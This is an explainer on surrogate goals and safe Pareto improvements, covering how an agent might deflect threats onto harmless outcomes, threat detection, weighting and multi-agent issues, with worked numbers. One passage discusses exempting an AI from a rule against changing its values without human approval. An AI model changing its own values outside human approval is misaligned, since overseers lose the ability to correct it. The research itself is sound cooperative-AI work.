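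In one of their examples, two countries dispute a sea passage opened by melting ice. Each secretly writes down whether it would send its navy or only announce a claim. They then reveal what they wrote and follow a rule they agreed on beforehand. If both wrote "navy", a coin toss decides between a war worth −10 to each and joint control worth 2 to each, for an average of −4. Everyone can see whether the countries obey the rule. Since the rule changes the real payoffs, the countries can play by their true values and need no representatives.

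### From changed goals to responses

DiGiovanni's 2026 research agenda reformulates the idea by starting with the threat. It defines a surrogate threat only by its outcome, which must be bad for the threatener but not harm the original goal, so the definition applies whether or not the target has a surrogate goal. The key property is concession equivalence, which means responding to a surrogate threat about as readily as to a comparable default threat. A target can achieve this by adopting a surrogate goal or by committing to a policy, as Clifton had suggested in 2020. Clifton also took part in the joint work on which DiGiovanni bases this part of the agenda. Oesterheld and colleagues take a similar approach in their 2026 experiment, which compares how language models respond to the two kinds of threat.

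One advantage of a policy for responding to threats is that it needn't change the target's behaviour when nobody is threatening it, although the target still has to recognize threats. An agent that really hates platinum spheres, by contrast, has a reason to prevent them even when they have nothing to do with a threat. The policy can also apply to agents with no clear utility function to change, which Baumann notes probably includes most people. For example, researchers can measure how often a language model gives in to threats, although it may be impossible to say whether the model cares about burnt money.

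A response policy might also be allowed under rules that would block a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. Depending on the wording, such a rule might still let the AI adopt a new policy for responding to threats. DiGiovanni instead proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans.

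But a policy may be harder to trust than a goal. An agent with a real surrogate goal gives in to a surrogate threat because it wants to prevent the outcome. If the agent only has a policy, it doesn't care about that outcome and would do better to refuse when threatened, so the threatener has to trust the commitment that stops it from refusing. More generally, existing results on when agents would agree to safe Pareto improvements assume that each side can verify exactly how the other would have acted in different circumstances. DiGiovanni asks whether developers could avoid this requirement by giving an AI an actual surrogate goal and leaving all the bargaining to it, since others would then only have to verify the change of goal. If that works, the change of values that the 2026 version makes optional would still help convince the other side.

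Concession equivalence also doesn't limit how much the parties demand in the first place. If both expect a safe Pareto improvement to soften any conflict, they may demand more, much as people with insurance may take more risks. DiGiovanni considers two ways to rule this out. Under *participation independence*, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side hadn't taken part in the improvement. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part.

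An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose it demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the other side would stay out. If the other side does stay out, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. Oesterheld has a similar worry about someone who plans to hand over their resources in twenty years to an AI with a surrogate goal, and who makes many decisions differently in the meantime because they expect that protection. It is still unclear which condition other parties would insist on.

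Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the original argument for safe Pareto improvements. In the Demand Game, Aliceland's parliament can be sure the new instructions do at least as well as the default ones, but not that they do better than every other set of instructions. For example, if the parliament thought Bobbesia would go along with this, it might prefer to have its commission value an unarmed clash at −1, which would make the commission bolder. The broader definition from 2024, which compares the improvement with any original strategies the players might have had, is partly an attempt to close this gap.

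The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists several later pieces from 2026, including DiGiovanni's plans for the 2027 agenda. They deal mostly with whether each party would choose to take part in a safe Pareto improvement. One post argues that researchers should stop assuming that bargainers play an equilibrium and instead ask what each could reasonably believe about the others. Another examines why an agent might opt out of an improvement that would benefit everyone. The agent might hope to have higher demands met, prefer a different improvement, or want to signal that it is aggressive.

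## Choosing a harmless target

Baumann's platinum sphere is a clear example of a surrogate goal, but an agent that wanted protection would probably need something better. Besides being harmless, the surrogate must not interfere with what the agent does when nobody is threatening it. Threateners must also still prefer targeting the surrogate over the original goal when prices change or when they want to make a larger threat.

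### Interference with ordinary life

An agent that takes on a new goal usually pursues its old ones less effectively, because it diverts effort to the new one. Suppose the agent negotiating for the business in the advertising case simply comes to hate the burning of money. Oesterheld and colleagues worry that such an agent might spend resources campaigning against art installations in which people burn banknotes to protest against capitalism, without benefiting the business owner.

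Baumann suggests choosing something so rare that it almost never comes up. Platinum spheres 42.82 cm across don't usually occur naturally, and specifying a particular temperature or a complicated, irregular shape could narrow the description further.

But rarity doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent also cares about spheres that might be made. If a sphere is as bad as death to the agent, and anyone with enough platinum can make one, the agent has a reason to be constantly on guard. Suppose it counts a sphere as a loss of 100 and thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody will make one this year as a prank. It would then accept a loss of up to 1 this year in exchange for complete protection, although that protection is worth nothing by its original goal. Keeping its aversion to spheres secret would reduce the risk, but threateners have to know about it, and pranksters will hear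 of it too.

A surrogate goal can also fail if the agent protects it too well. An agent that dreads the sphere has a reason to buy up the world's platinum or lobby for a ban on large spheres. If it succeeds, threateners can no longer threaten to make one, and they go back to threatening the agent's life.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky addresses a similar problem with his decoy by suggesting an event that nobody otherwise cares about but that would happen at least once in the normal course of history. An AI would have less reason to delete this decoy, since the event would happen even if the AI didn't treat it as terrible. But the designers would have to keep the penalty low enough that the AI made only a small effort to prevent the event and didn't neglect everything else. Choosing such an event gives up the rarity that Baumann wants. The low penalty also makes the decoy worse at deflecting threats,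 since a threatener gains little by threatening an outcome that the target only mildly dislikes.

### Dormant surrogates

Baumann considers a dormant surrogate goal a more elegant solution. The target sets up a trigger that adds the goal only when someone threatens the target. Until then, the target judges everything by its original goal, so it has no reason to hoard platinum or campaign against artists.

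Baumann also describes this, less formally, as disliking spheres only if someone makes them as the result of a threat, which isn't quite the same. An agent that permanently dislikes spheres made by threateners still has a reason to buy up platinum, so that nobody can threaten it with a sphere, but an agent with a trigger has no such reason until a threat arrives. It may well then try to stop the threatener from making the sphere, but it would also have tried to stop someone who threatened its life.

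The dormant version therefore answers the objection about guarding. However, Baumann notes that an agent that never acts on its surrogate goal gives observers little evidence that it has one. The dormant version also requires the target to recognize threats reliably. If the target misses a surrogate threat, it remains indifferent to the sphere and refuses, and the threatener learns to use default threats instead. If it sees threats where there are none, it spends money preventing harmless things. For example, an artist who burns banknotes for a living might offer to spare $100 for a fee, and a target that mistook this for a threat might pay.

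Such mistakes matter less for the original goal. Hostile advertisements hurt the business whether the rival runs them as a punishment or to win customers, so the owner has a reason to prevent them either way. With a dormant surrogate, the target should care about burnt money only if the burning carries out a threat, so it has to judge why the other party is burning the money.

The essay *Extortion and trade negotiations* lists conditions that a threat detector could try to apply. Surrender must be the best outcome for the extorter, but worse for the victim than the default in which no threat is made. Carrying out the threat must leave both worse off than that default. Ordinary hard bargaining, in which each side keeps threatening to walk away, fails the requirement of harm to the victim because walking away only returns both sides to the default.

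A dormant surrogate goal makes the requirement that the victim end up worse off circular. A platinum sphere leaves the target no worse off than the default under its original goal, so threatening to make one is extortion only if the surrogate goal is active. But the surrogate goal becomes active only when the target detects a threat. The detector would therefore have to check whether the proposal would be extortion if the target already hated spheres.

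Disagreement about the default would also confuse a detector. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought that by default countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. The same essay describes a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. This looks like blackmail, but the couple may have wandered into a picture of somebody else. Or he may work where such couples meet, without intending blackmail, because photographers who work elsewhere can't make a living. A foundry that casts platinum spheres of many sizes and charges a fee to skip one would be just as hard to classify.

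Choosing a rare target also makes threats easier to recognize. Practically nobody wants a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across for its own sake, so someone who offers not to make one in exchange for money is almost certainly making a threat. Burning banknotes is less conclusive, because people sometimes do it for other reasons. Real threateners have no reason to disguise a surrogate threat, because the threatened party won't pay unless it recognizes the threat. It is harder to identify people who would have done the harmless thing anyway and pretend that it is a threat. Baumann thinks that teaching AI systems to detect threats reliably may be critical to avoiding the worst outcomes from AI.

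### Threats that hit both goals

Suppose a target that fears death adopts the surrogate goal of preventing murder. A threatener can now attack both goals with a single death threat. If the target counts its own death as a loss of 100 and the murder as a further loss of 100, the threat puts twice as much pressure on it as before and is no harder to carry out. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate that is as independent of the original goal as possible, so that a threatener can't violate both with the same act.

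Even if the goals are independent, a threatener may choose to threaten both. Suppose the demand is worth 40 and the target thinks there is a 25% chance that the threatener will follow through. If death and the sphere each count as a loss of 100, either threat alone carries an expected loss of 25, so the target refuses. Together they carry an expected loss of 50, so the target gives in. Making the sphere worse than death doesn't necessarily help. If it counted as a loss of 150, the expected loss from the sphere alone would be 37.5, and the threatener would still need to add the death threat.

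Baumann's solution is to make the surrogate scalable. The target could hate spheres more the larger they are, with no upper limit, instead of hating one particular sphere. A threatener that wants to make a stronger threat can then threaten to create a bigger sphere instead of threatening the target's life.

How fast the penalty grows also matters. If it grew in proportion to the sphere's diameter, a threatener would need eight times as much platinum to double the pressure, because volume grows with the cube of diameter. At some point, adding a death threat would be cheaper. If the penalty grew in proportion to weight, the threatener would need only twice as much platinum.

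Burnt money can have a similar problem. Suppose the first $100 of hostile advertising would do 100 units of damage to the business and the second $100 would do only 40, because most customers would already have seen the advertisements. If the agent applies the same scale to burnt money but counts it separately, burning $200 counts as 140 units of damage, while burning $100 and spending $100 on advertisements counts as 200. The threatener would choose the mixture, which could do real damage. The agent can prevent this by adding the two sums together before applying the scale, so that $200 counts as 140 however the threatener divides it.

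### Costs that change together

The surrogate threat should also cost the threatener about as much to carry out as a default threat that puts the same pressure on the target. In the worked example, either threat cost the threatener 10 to carry out, and it expected to gain 26.5. If platinum becomes more expensive and the sphere costs 20, the surrogate threat is worth only 25 to the threatener, so it goes back to death threats. If platinum becomes cheaper and the sphere costs 5, the surrogate threat is worth 27.25. The threatener will keep using it, but extortion has become more profitable and may attract other threateners.

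The cost of making a platinum sphere has little to do with the cost of killing someone. As Baumann notes, advances in mining could make the sphere easy to produce, or other uses of platinum could make it hard. A solid sphere 42.82 cm across would weigh about 880 kg, so a threatener would have to tie up a lot of money in platinum. But it could later melt the sphere down and sell the metal, so its net cost would be much lower than the price of the platinum. The cost also varies between threateners. A mining company could make the sphere more easily than a street gang could, but the gang might find murder easier.

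Burning the same sum of money avoids these problems when the default threat also consists of spending money. In the advertising case, the threatener gives up $100 whether it buys advertisements or burns the money. A rich threatener can spare $100 more easily than a poor one, but this is equally true of both threats. If advertising becomes half as effective, the agent will fear both the $100 of hostile advertisements and the burning half as much, because it cares about the two equally.

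The match is worse if carrying out the default threat has drawbacks for the threatener beyond the money spent. In one scenario from Oesterheld and colleagues, a fraudulent company called ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its business directory. The surrogate threat is to burn the amount of money that spreading the rumours would have cost. In reality, ScamCo might also risk a lawsuit by spreading rumours, but not by burning its own money. The surrogate threat would then be less risky to carry out, so the restaurant would become a slightly more attractive victim.

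The target may also have defenses that work against only one of the threats. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a business could respond to negative advertisements with positive ones, but it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for burnt money. Suppose a $30 campaign would prevent most of the damage from negative advertisements. If the agent treats burnt money as equivalent to the full damage, it will give in to surrogate threats more often than to default threats. One possible test is to measure how much other agents can extract from the target with each kind of threat.

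#### A different surrogate for each environment

Baumann's more general proposal is a "surrogate goal function". The target adopts a rule that assigns a surrogate to every environment, so that threats always remain as attractive as they would have been without the rule. If a default threat costs C(e) to carry out in environment e, the rule should choose a harmless outcome that puts the same pressure on the target and also costs about C(e). For example, it might require a larger sphere when platinum is cheap, or a different material when platinum is unavailable. A simple version of such a rule uses burning money as the surrogate, with $100 burned for a $100 threat and $5,000 for a $5,000 threat.

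More complicated rules require more information. The target and the threatener have to agree on which environment they are in and which surrogate the rule assigns to it. The target also has to know how much the threatener would lose from each threat, which the threatener may prefer not to reveal.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda suggests another way to handle changing costs. In principle, a concession-equivalent target could let the threatener propose any costly but harmless outcome. The target would then work out what that outcome would cost and respond as it would to a default threat that cost about the same. The threatener could switch from platinum to gold when prices changed, but the target would still have to estimate those costs.

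Baumann hopes that future AI systems will be able to work out the details, or that small errors won't matter much. He also imagines threateners explaining to their targets how best to set up a surrogate, in exchange for one that slightly favours the threateners. Threateners would often know best how burdensome their threats are to them, but they would have a reason to exaggerate the burden of the surrogate threat, since they benefit if it is lighter than the target believes.

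### When several agents share a goal

Suppose the target has three relatives who also want it to stay alive, and all four adopt different surrogates. A threat to kill the target puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make the target's sphere puts pressure only on the target. If each would pay the same amount, the death threat can bring in up to four times as much money. The threatener could threaten all four surrogates, but it would have to make four different objects to carry out the threats. Baumann concludes that threateners may prefer to keep threatening the original goal.

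If everyone adopts the same surrogate, threats may put pressure on people they would previously have hardly affected. A cousin who cares much more about her own children than about the target might pay little to save the target's life. But if she hates the sphere as much as the target does, she may pay a large sum to prevent it. A threatener may also sometimes do better by threatening people individually, which is difficult if they all share one surrogate.

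Burnt money would be especially vulnerable to this problem. Suppose a hundred businesses make their agents averse to anyone burning $100. An extortionist could demand money from all of them and carry out every threat by burning $100 once. Hostile advertisements against all hundred businesses would have cost $10,000. Each agent should therefore care only about money that the extortionist burns because its own business refused, so that the extortionist has to burn a separate $100 for each business that refuses.

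#### A distance-preserving mapping

Baumann's solution is an isometric mapping from original goals to surrogate goals, in which two agents with the same original goal get the same surrogate, and two whose goals differ get surrogates that differ by the same amount. The family could do this by assigning each member a sphere of a different size. Everyone would then care about each person's sphere as much as they cared about that person. If the cousin cared a tenth as much about the target's life as the target did, she would also care a tenth as much about the target's sphere. A threat to make the sphere would pressure the same people, in the same proportions, as a threat to kill the target.

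Getting everyone to use the same mapping would be hard, because the choice of surrogates is arbitrary. Agents can make their surrogates different by using long strings of random numbers, but agents that want the same surrogate and can't communicate need a focal point.

Even after settling on a mapping, some agents might do better by departing from it. Baumann suggests that an agent might choose a less common surrogate to attract fewer threats and waste fewer resources on them. Or it might choose a common surrogate if other agents sharing it were powerful enough to prohibit threats.

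One relative might also refuse to care about the target's sphere, to avoid helping pay to prevent it. If all four had been equally willing to pay, a threatener could now expect a quarter less from threatening the sphere than from threatening the target's life. The threatener would probably go back to death threats, so the relative has good reason to cooperate. In a group of a thousand, however, one defector would reduce the threatener's income by only 0.1%. If the surrogate were slightly more attractive to threateners than the original goal, they would keep using it, and the defector would still benefit without paying. Other members might reason the same way, and if enough of them defected, threateners would switch back to the original goal.

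Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a threat against one agent may also involve a third, while a simple surrogate threat would not affect that third agent. For example, a supplier that depends on the restaurant might help it fight damaging rumours, but would have no reason to care if ScamCo burned some money. The restaurant might then have to face the surrogate threat alone. Baumann acknowledges that researchers don't yet understand threats among many agents well enough to predict the effect of these incentives.

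### Surrogates that do good

Baumann also considers having the target adopt the surrogate goal of preventing something it originally considered close to ideal, so that carrying out a threat would make the world better. In the advertising case, the target might be as motivated to stop the threatener from giving $100 to the owner's favourite charity as from spending $100 on hostile advertisements.

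The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the benefit. If the outcome is worth 20 under the original goal, the surrogate goal has to assign it a loss of 120, so that the modified target still considers it a loss of 100 overall. With the probabilities in the worked example, this reduces the expected loss under the original goal to 25, compared with 28 for a harmless surrogate.

If this surrogate goal were always active, the target would try to prevent some of the things it had originally wanted most. Baumann suggests that making the goal dormant might solve this, but then mistakes in detecting threats would do more harm. A target that mistook an ordinary donor for a threatener might pay the donor not to give to the charity. Baumann considers this variant particularly brittle, but says that turning the worst outcomes of threats into utopian ones would be a surprisingly strong result.

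It may also be hard to find suitable outcomes. If the threatener could do something worth 20 to the owner at a cost of 10, the owner could pay it 15 to do so, and both would benefit. So the owner has probably already bought most such benefits that it can afford. The ones it can't afford could matter for s-risks. A threatener that could fill a region of space with suffering might be able to fill it with happiness at a similar cost, and the target might have no way to pay for this.

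### Surrogates left unspecified

Surrogate goals are hard to specify, so Baumann suggests that the target of a threat might describe one indirectly. This borrows from indirect normativity, which defines ethical goals through a description such as "what I would care about after a century of reflection". The target would care about whatever surrogate goal it would choose if it could figure out and implement all the details, so it wouldn't need to solve the problems of scale and cost in advance.

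A threatener can't effectively threaten a goal that nobody has identified. Suppose both sides think that a sphere, a cube and burnt money are equally likely to be the ideal surrogate. A threat to make the sphere then puts only a third as much pressure on the target as it would if both were sure the sphere was ideal. The threatener could threaten all three, but carrying out the threat would take about three times the resources, so it would probably prefer to threaten the target's life, which the target certainly cares about.

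An indirect surrogate therefore seems to require a threatener that can work out the ideal surrogate, now or later. If both sides expect the threatener to work it out later, the threatener can already threaten to bring about whatever outcome the surrogate goal turns out to forbid. Baumann speculates that the ideal surrogate might compensate for the remaining uncertainty by being more attractive to threateners in other ways. Building such an indirect description into an AI system may also be hard.

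## How much weight the surrogate should get

If the target reacts too weakly to surrogate threats, the threatener will keep threatening the original goal. If it reacts too strongly, it becomes easier to extort than it was before. The worked example shows where the boundary lies between too weak and too strong. The concession is worth 40, and an executed default threat harms the target by 100 and the threatener by 10. The target concedes 70% of the time, and the threatener carries out half of the threats that the target refuses. The threatener therefore expects to gain 26.5 from a default threat, while the target expects to lose 43, including 15 from executed threats.

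### Two measures of weight

The weight of a surrogate goal can mean how often the target concedes to a surrogate threat that is as hard for the threatener to carry out as the default threat. Oesterheld and colleagues use this concession rate when they test language models. DiGiovanni instead measures weight by how much easier a surrogate threat can be to carry out while still winning concessions as often as the default threat.

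DiGiovanni calls a target *α-concession-equivalent* if, for any demand, it is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. If α is 2, the target responds to a threat to burn $50 as it would to a threat to spend $100 on hostile advertising. If α is 0.5, the threatener would have to threaten to burn $200 to get the same response. DiGiovanni uses "concession-equivalent" without a number to mean that α is very slightly above 1.

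The words "for any demand" matter because a target could respond equally to default and surrogate threats for one demand but not for another. Suppose it concedes to 70% of threats of either kind when the demand is worth 40. When the demand is worth 80, it concedes to 30% of default threats but only 20% of surrogate threats. A threatener making the larger demand expects 20.5 from a default threat and 12 from a surrogate threat, so it will threaten the original goal.

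The condition that the threats be equally credible matters because a cheaper threat is easier to believe. If burning $50 is enough, the threatener may follow through more often than if it had to spend $100 on advertisements, and the target may then concede more often while still meeting the definition. If the target's concession rate rose from 70% to 75%, its expected loss, measured by the original goal, would rise from 28 to 30.

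The two measures can differ greatly for the same target. Suppose that default threats costing the threatener 5, 10 and 20 to execute would win concessions 50%, 70% and 72% of the time. (The threatener chooses the threat that costs 10, because the one that costs 20 earns it only 26.) A target with α = 0.5 gives the surrogate half the weight, so it reacts to a surrogate threat costing 10 as it would to a default threat costing 5. It concedes 50% of the time, 20 percentage points less than it would to a default threat costing 10. A target with α = 2 gives the surrogate double the weight and reacts as it would to a default threat costing 20, so it concedes 72% of the time, only 2 points more than it would to a default threat costing 10.

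Concession rates alone might therefore make the target with α = 2 look almost perfectly calibrated, even though threatening it takes half the resources it used to. A target that gives in to every threat has a concession rate of 100% whatever α is.

### Too little weight

Suppose the threatener loses 10 when it carries out the surrogate threat, the same as for the default threat, but wins concessions only half the time. It then expects to gain 0.5 × 40 = 20 from concessions and lose 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 from carrying out threats, for a net gain of 17.5. It can get 26.5 by threatening the original goal, so it does that instead. The target still expects to lose 43, as it would without a surrogate goal.

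The threatener could try a bigger surrogate threat. If α is 0.5, a surrogate threat that costs 20 to execute wins concessions 70% of the time, and the threatener expects 28 − 3 = 25. That is much better than 17.5 but still below 26.5.

The target could also try to make up for its resistance by choosing a surrogate threat that the threatener loses very little by carrying out, but this can only help slightly. Even if the threatener lost nothing by carrying out the surrogate threat, it would need concessions at least 66.25% of the time to earn 26.5. Most of its income comes from concessions, and it loses only 1.5 per threat to execution, so reducing that loss can't compensate for a target that resists surrogate threats much more than default ones.

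The surrogate could get too little weight by accident. For example, Oesterheld and colleagues worry that a language model might give in less readily to a surrogate threat if it knows the threat can't hurt its user.

### Equal weight

If the surrogate gets the same weight as the original goal, the threatener expects 26.5 from either threat. The target's expected loss, measured by its original goal, then depends on which threat the threatener chooses. The loss is 28 if every threatener switches to the surrogate, 35.5 if half do, and 43 if none do.

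Considerations outside the example will often break the tie. A threatener may prefer burning money to spreading rumours because it fears a lawsuit or would rather not hurt anyone. But it will make the default threat unless it first learns about the surrogate goal. If finding out reduces its payoff by even 0.1, a threatener that expects exactly the same return from both threats won't do it.

Oesterheld and colleagues study equal weight partly because they think it is harder to implement. The agent has to respond to one kind of threat as it would to another, which is a more specific task than giving in less to one kind. They say their methods could easily be extended to make an agent give in less. The need for precision also makes equal weight a weaker goal for designers. If designers aim for α = 1 and are as likely to fall short as to overshoot, about half of their agents will give threateners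 a reason to keep targeting the original goal.

### Slightly more weight

The usual recommendation is to make the surrogate slightly more attractive to threateners than the original goal. With α = 1.01, the agent in the advertising case reacts to about $99 being burned as it would to $100 being spent on hostile advertising. In the worked example, this raises the threatener's expected gain from 26.5 to 26.515, which gives it a reason to target the surrogate instead. The target's expected loss, measured by its original goal, is 28 if demands and the number of threats stay the same. Baumann likewise says that an infinitesimal concession to threateners would be enough if there were no private information.

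The extra 0.015 comes from the threatener wasting slightly less when it carries out threats, not from the target. The bonus therefore can't exceed the 1.5 per threat that the threatener loses through execution, however high α is, as long as the target concedes at the same rate and the demand doesn't change.

A bonus of 0.015 may be too small to change anyone's behaviour. If learning about the surrogate goal lowers the threatener's payoff by 0.1 per threat, α has to be at least 1.07 to make up for that. DiGiovanni points out that a higher ratio can also compensate threateners for the risk that the target isn't concession-equivalent. Baumann (2019) shows in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* that uncertainty can require much more than a marginal increase.

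#### What the bonus costs the target

The target pays for the bonus only indirectly, if lower costs lead threateners to demand more or to make more threats. Baumann estimates the effect on demands by treating a threat as a bargaining problem. Each side compares a deal with what it expects if there is no deal, and the two split the gain from dealing evenly. (This is the Nash bargaining solution for the case where one side's loss is the other's gain.)

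With a 50% chance of execution, the target expects to lose 50 without a deal and the threatener expects to lose 5. Splitting the gains from a deal evenly gives a concession of 22.5, which leaves each side 27.5 better off than without a deal. If the threatener would lose 9.9 instead of 10 from execution, its expected loss without a deal falls to 4.95, and the concession rises to 22.525. If it would lose 5, the concession rises to 23.75. In general, the concession rises by half the reduction in the threatener's loss from execution, multiplied by the chance of execution.

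These concessions are smaller than the 40 in the worked example, where the threatener drives a harder bargain. Baumann says it is debatable what each side should expect when there is no deal, and he is mainly interested in the direction of the effect. Still, the target seems to lose little in this model. A 1% discount on execution raises the demand by 0.025, whereas deflecting the threat saves the target 15.

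The size of the threatened harm doesn't affect how much the bonus raises the demand. If an executed default threat did 10,000 of harm instead of 100, and the chances of concession and execution stayed the same, deflection would save 1,500, while the demand would still rise by only 0.025. A target that faces catastrophic threats can therefore set a fairly generous bonus.

### Much more weight

Giving the surrogate a large bonus can encourage new threats, which an analysis of existing threats alone would miss. Some threats aren't made because the threatener wouldn't gain from them, and a surrogate that is easy to threaten can make them worthwhile.

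Suppose a threatener wants a concession worth 10. The target would concede 10% of the time, and the threatener would carry out half of the refused threats, losing 3 each time. On average, it would gain 0.1 × 10 = 1 from concessions and lose 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.35 from carrying out threats. It expects to lose 0.35 overall, so it leaves the target alone. With α = 2, the threatener can make a surrogate threat that wins concessions just as often, but it loses only 1.5 each time it carries one out. Its expected loss from carrying out threats falls to 0.675, so it now expects to gain 0.325 overall and makes the threat.

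With every such threat, the target loses 1 in concessions, measured by its original goal, that it would otherwise have kept. Fifteen of them would cancel the benefit of deflecting one of the larger threats in the worked example. An α just above 1 would have given the target almost all of that benefit, so it gets very little in return for attracting these threats.

The number of new threats depends on how many were close to being profitable. This threatener would have lost 1.35 through execution for every 1 it gained in concessions, so it gains from making the threat only when α exceeds 1.35. With α = 1.01, the only new threats are those that were within about 1% of breaking even. Nobody has estimated how many threats fall in this range, and the number presumably varies a lot between targets.

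If the best available surrogate is too cheap, the target can require the threatener to add a cost. Suppose making the platinum sphere costs 5 and carrying out the default threat costs 10. The target could commit to taking the sphere seriously only if the threatener also promised to burn another 4.9. The surrogate threat would cost 9.9, which is low enough that existing threateners would switch to it but too high to attract many new ones.

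### Responding less to default threats

A target can make default threats less attractive instead of making surrogate threats more attractive. Suppose it starts conceding to only 50% of default threats, down from 70%, and still concedes to 70% of surrogate threats. The threatener expects 26.5 from the surrogate threat, as before, but only 17.5 from the default threat. This gives the threatener a much stronger reason to switch than a 1% discount does, and it makes no new threats profitable.

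However, the threatener has to know about the surrogate goal. If it doesn't, perhaps through incompetence, it makes a default threat to a target that has become more likely to refuse. The target then expects to lose 0.5 × 40 = 20 through concessions and 0.25 × 100 = 25 through executed threats, for a total of 45, compared with 43 if it had changed nothing. The threatener's expected payoff also falls, from 26.5 to 17.5. Because this design can hurt both sides, it isn't a safe Pareto improvement.

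The difference is only 2 here, but it grows with the threatened harm. If execution did 1,000 of harm, the expected loss would rise from 178 to 270. For harms below 80, the target would do better by refusing more often even if the threatener overlooked the surrogate, because the average loss from refusing would be smaller than the concession of 40.

Oesterheld and colleagues mention making the agent either slightly or much less likely to give in to default threats, and a slight reduction looks considerably better in this example. If the target concedes to 69% of default threats instead of 70%, the threatener's expected gain from them falls to 26.05, so it gains 0.45 by switching to surrogate threats, 30 times the incentive that α = 1.01 provides. If the threatener overlooks the surrogate goal, the target's expected loss rises only from 43 to 43.1.

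The target loses little from the larger incentive because refusing was already nearly as good as conceding. Each additional refusal brings the target an expected loss of 50 and saves it 40, for a net loss of 10, while the threatener loses 45. If the harm were 10,000, the target would lose nearly 5,000 on average from each additional refusal, and conceding even one percentage point less often would mean a substantial expected loss whenever a threatener failed to notice the surrogate. A cheaper surrogate would then be the safer way to provide an incentive, since it doesn't change the response to default threats.

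Baumann mentions an alternative, Stuart Armstrong's proposal to cut off the utility function at a certain level, which would also make the target respond less to the largest threats. If the target counted nothing as worse than a loss of 100, a threat to do 1,000 of harm would put no more pressure on it than a threat to do 100. But if it ever had to choose between those two outcomes, it would have no reason to pick the milder one. Baumann leaves a comparison of such variants to future research.

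### The case for threatener-neutrality

Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should be as close to threatener-neutral as possible, because threatener-friendly designs benefit threateners, while threatener-hostile designs may provoke them to punish the agent by targeting its original goal.

The worked example illustrates when punishment might be worthwhile for a threatener. If a hundred targets lowered their concession rate for default threats to 50% without adopting a surrogate goal, a threatener who made one threat against each would lose 9 per threat, or 900 in all. Suppose it could stop the rest from changing by punishing some of them, losing 10 for each one it punished. It would come out ahead by punishing up to 47 targets, since at 47 it would lose 470 and save 477 on the other 53. Each punished target would lose 100. A threatener-neutral change causes the threatener no losses, so punishment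 would have none to prevent.

This argument is weaker against a target that responds less to default threats but also offers a surrogate. A threatener can avoid the loss of 9 by switching to the surrogate, and it gives up much less by switching than by punishing anybody. The change still hurts threateners who can't switch. For example, a threatener may have signed a contract that obliges it to run hostile advertisements if the target refuses, or may have staked its reputation on doing so. Burning money wouldn't fulfill either commitment, so such a threatener has the same reason to punish the change as it would without a surrogate.

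### Why a small bonus is worth paying

If surrogate threats are exactly as attractive as default threats, the change is neutral, but the threatener has no reason to switch. Designers therefore have to choose whether to err toward making the surrogate too attractive or too unattractive. If it is slightly too unattractive, the target can lose the whole benefit of 15 per threat, whereas a slightly too attractive surrogate leads only to slightly higher demands and perhaps a few additional threats. It makes sense to err toward making it too attractive, and the larger the threatened harm, the further designers can go in that direction.

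However, the change is then only approximately a safe Pareto improvement, because it can leave some targets worse off. For example, a target that always gives in never has threats carried out against it, so it gains nothing from deflecting them, but it may face higher demands if the surrogate is easier to threaten. A target that only narrowly avoided being threatened before may also lose out. A target that adopts such a surrogate therefore can't be certain of doing at least as well as before, and has to judge that the extra demands and threats will harm it less than executed threats would have. When α is close to 1, that judgment doesn't need to be very precise.

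At α = 2, the target would have to know a good deal about potential threateners before it could be confident of benefiting. This loses one of the attractions of safe Pareto improvements, which is that the parties don't need to agree on such estimates.

### An upper limit on effort

The weight also affects how much the agent spends on protecting the surrogate. Yudkowsky's condition on Arbital is that the AI should make only a small effort to prevent the decoy event. Whether a given weight meets this condition depends on the agent's resources. An agent with resources worth 1,000 would spend up to a tenth of them to prevent with certainty an event it counted as a loss of 100. If it counted the event as a loss of 1,000, it might spend everything.

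To deflect a threat, however, the target has to consider the surrogate outcome about as bad as the harm the threatener would otherwise threaten. If that harm is the loss of everything the target cares about, a surrogate goal that is always active and concerns a common event can't satisfy both requirements. Choosing a rare outcome reduces the conflict, and a dormant surrogate goal avoids it until someone makes a threat.

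Too much weight can still waste resources after a threat arrives. Suppose that once the target has refused, it can prevent the execution by spending 60 on security. It wouldn't do so for a default threat, or for a surrogate threat with equal weight, since a 50% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of only 50. But if it considers the surrogate outcome twice as bad, its expected loss is 100, so it spends the 60. Using the 72% concession rate from above, the loss to the original goal is then 28.8 from concessions and 16.8 from security spending. The total of 45.6 is more than the 43 it would have been without a surrogate goal.

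Even equal weight doesn't help if security is cheap. If security cost 40, the target would buy it against both default and surrogate threats. It would lose 28 through concessions and 12 through security in either case, so the surrogate goal would save nothing. An AI agent's owner would prefer that the agent not buy security against surrogate threats. But if the agent stopped defending the surrogate, threateners could rely on being able to carry out surrogate threats, which might make those threats more profitable than default ones.

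The table below compares the designs using the numbers from the worked example. The target's loss is in terms of its original goal and excludes any spending on security.

| Design | Threatener's expected gain, default threat | Threatener's expected gain, surrogate threat | Target's expected loss | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate goal | 26.5 | none available | 43 | Executed threats harm the original goal |
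| Too little weight: surrogate threats win half the time | 26.5 | 17.5 | 43 | Threateners keep threatening the original goal |
| Equal weight: α = 1 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 28 to 43 | Indifferent threateners may not switch |
| Slightly more weight: α = 1.01 | 26.5 | 26.515 | 28, plus a very small rise in demands | The bonus may be too small to notice |
| Much more weight: α = 2 | 26.5 | 27.25 | 28, plus higher demands and 1 for each new small threat like the one above | Threats that didn't pay before become profitable |
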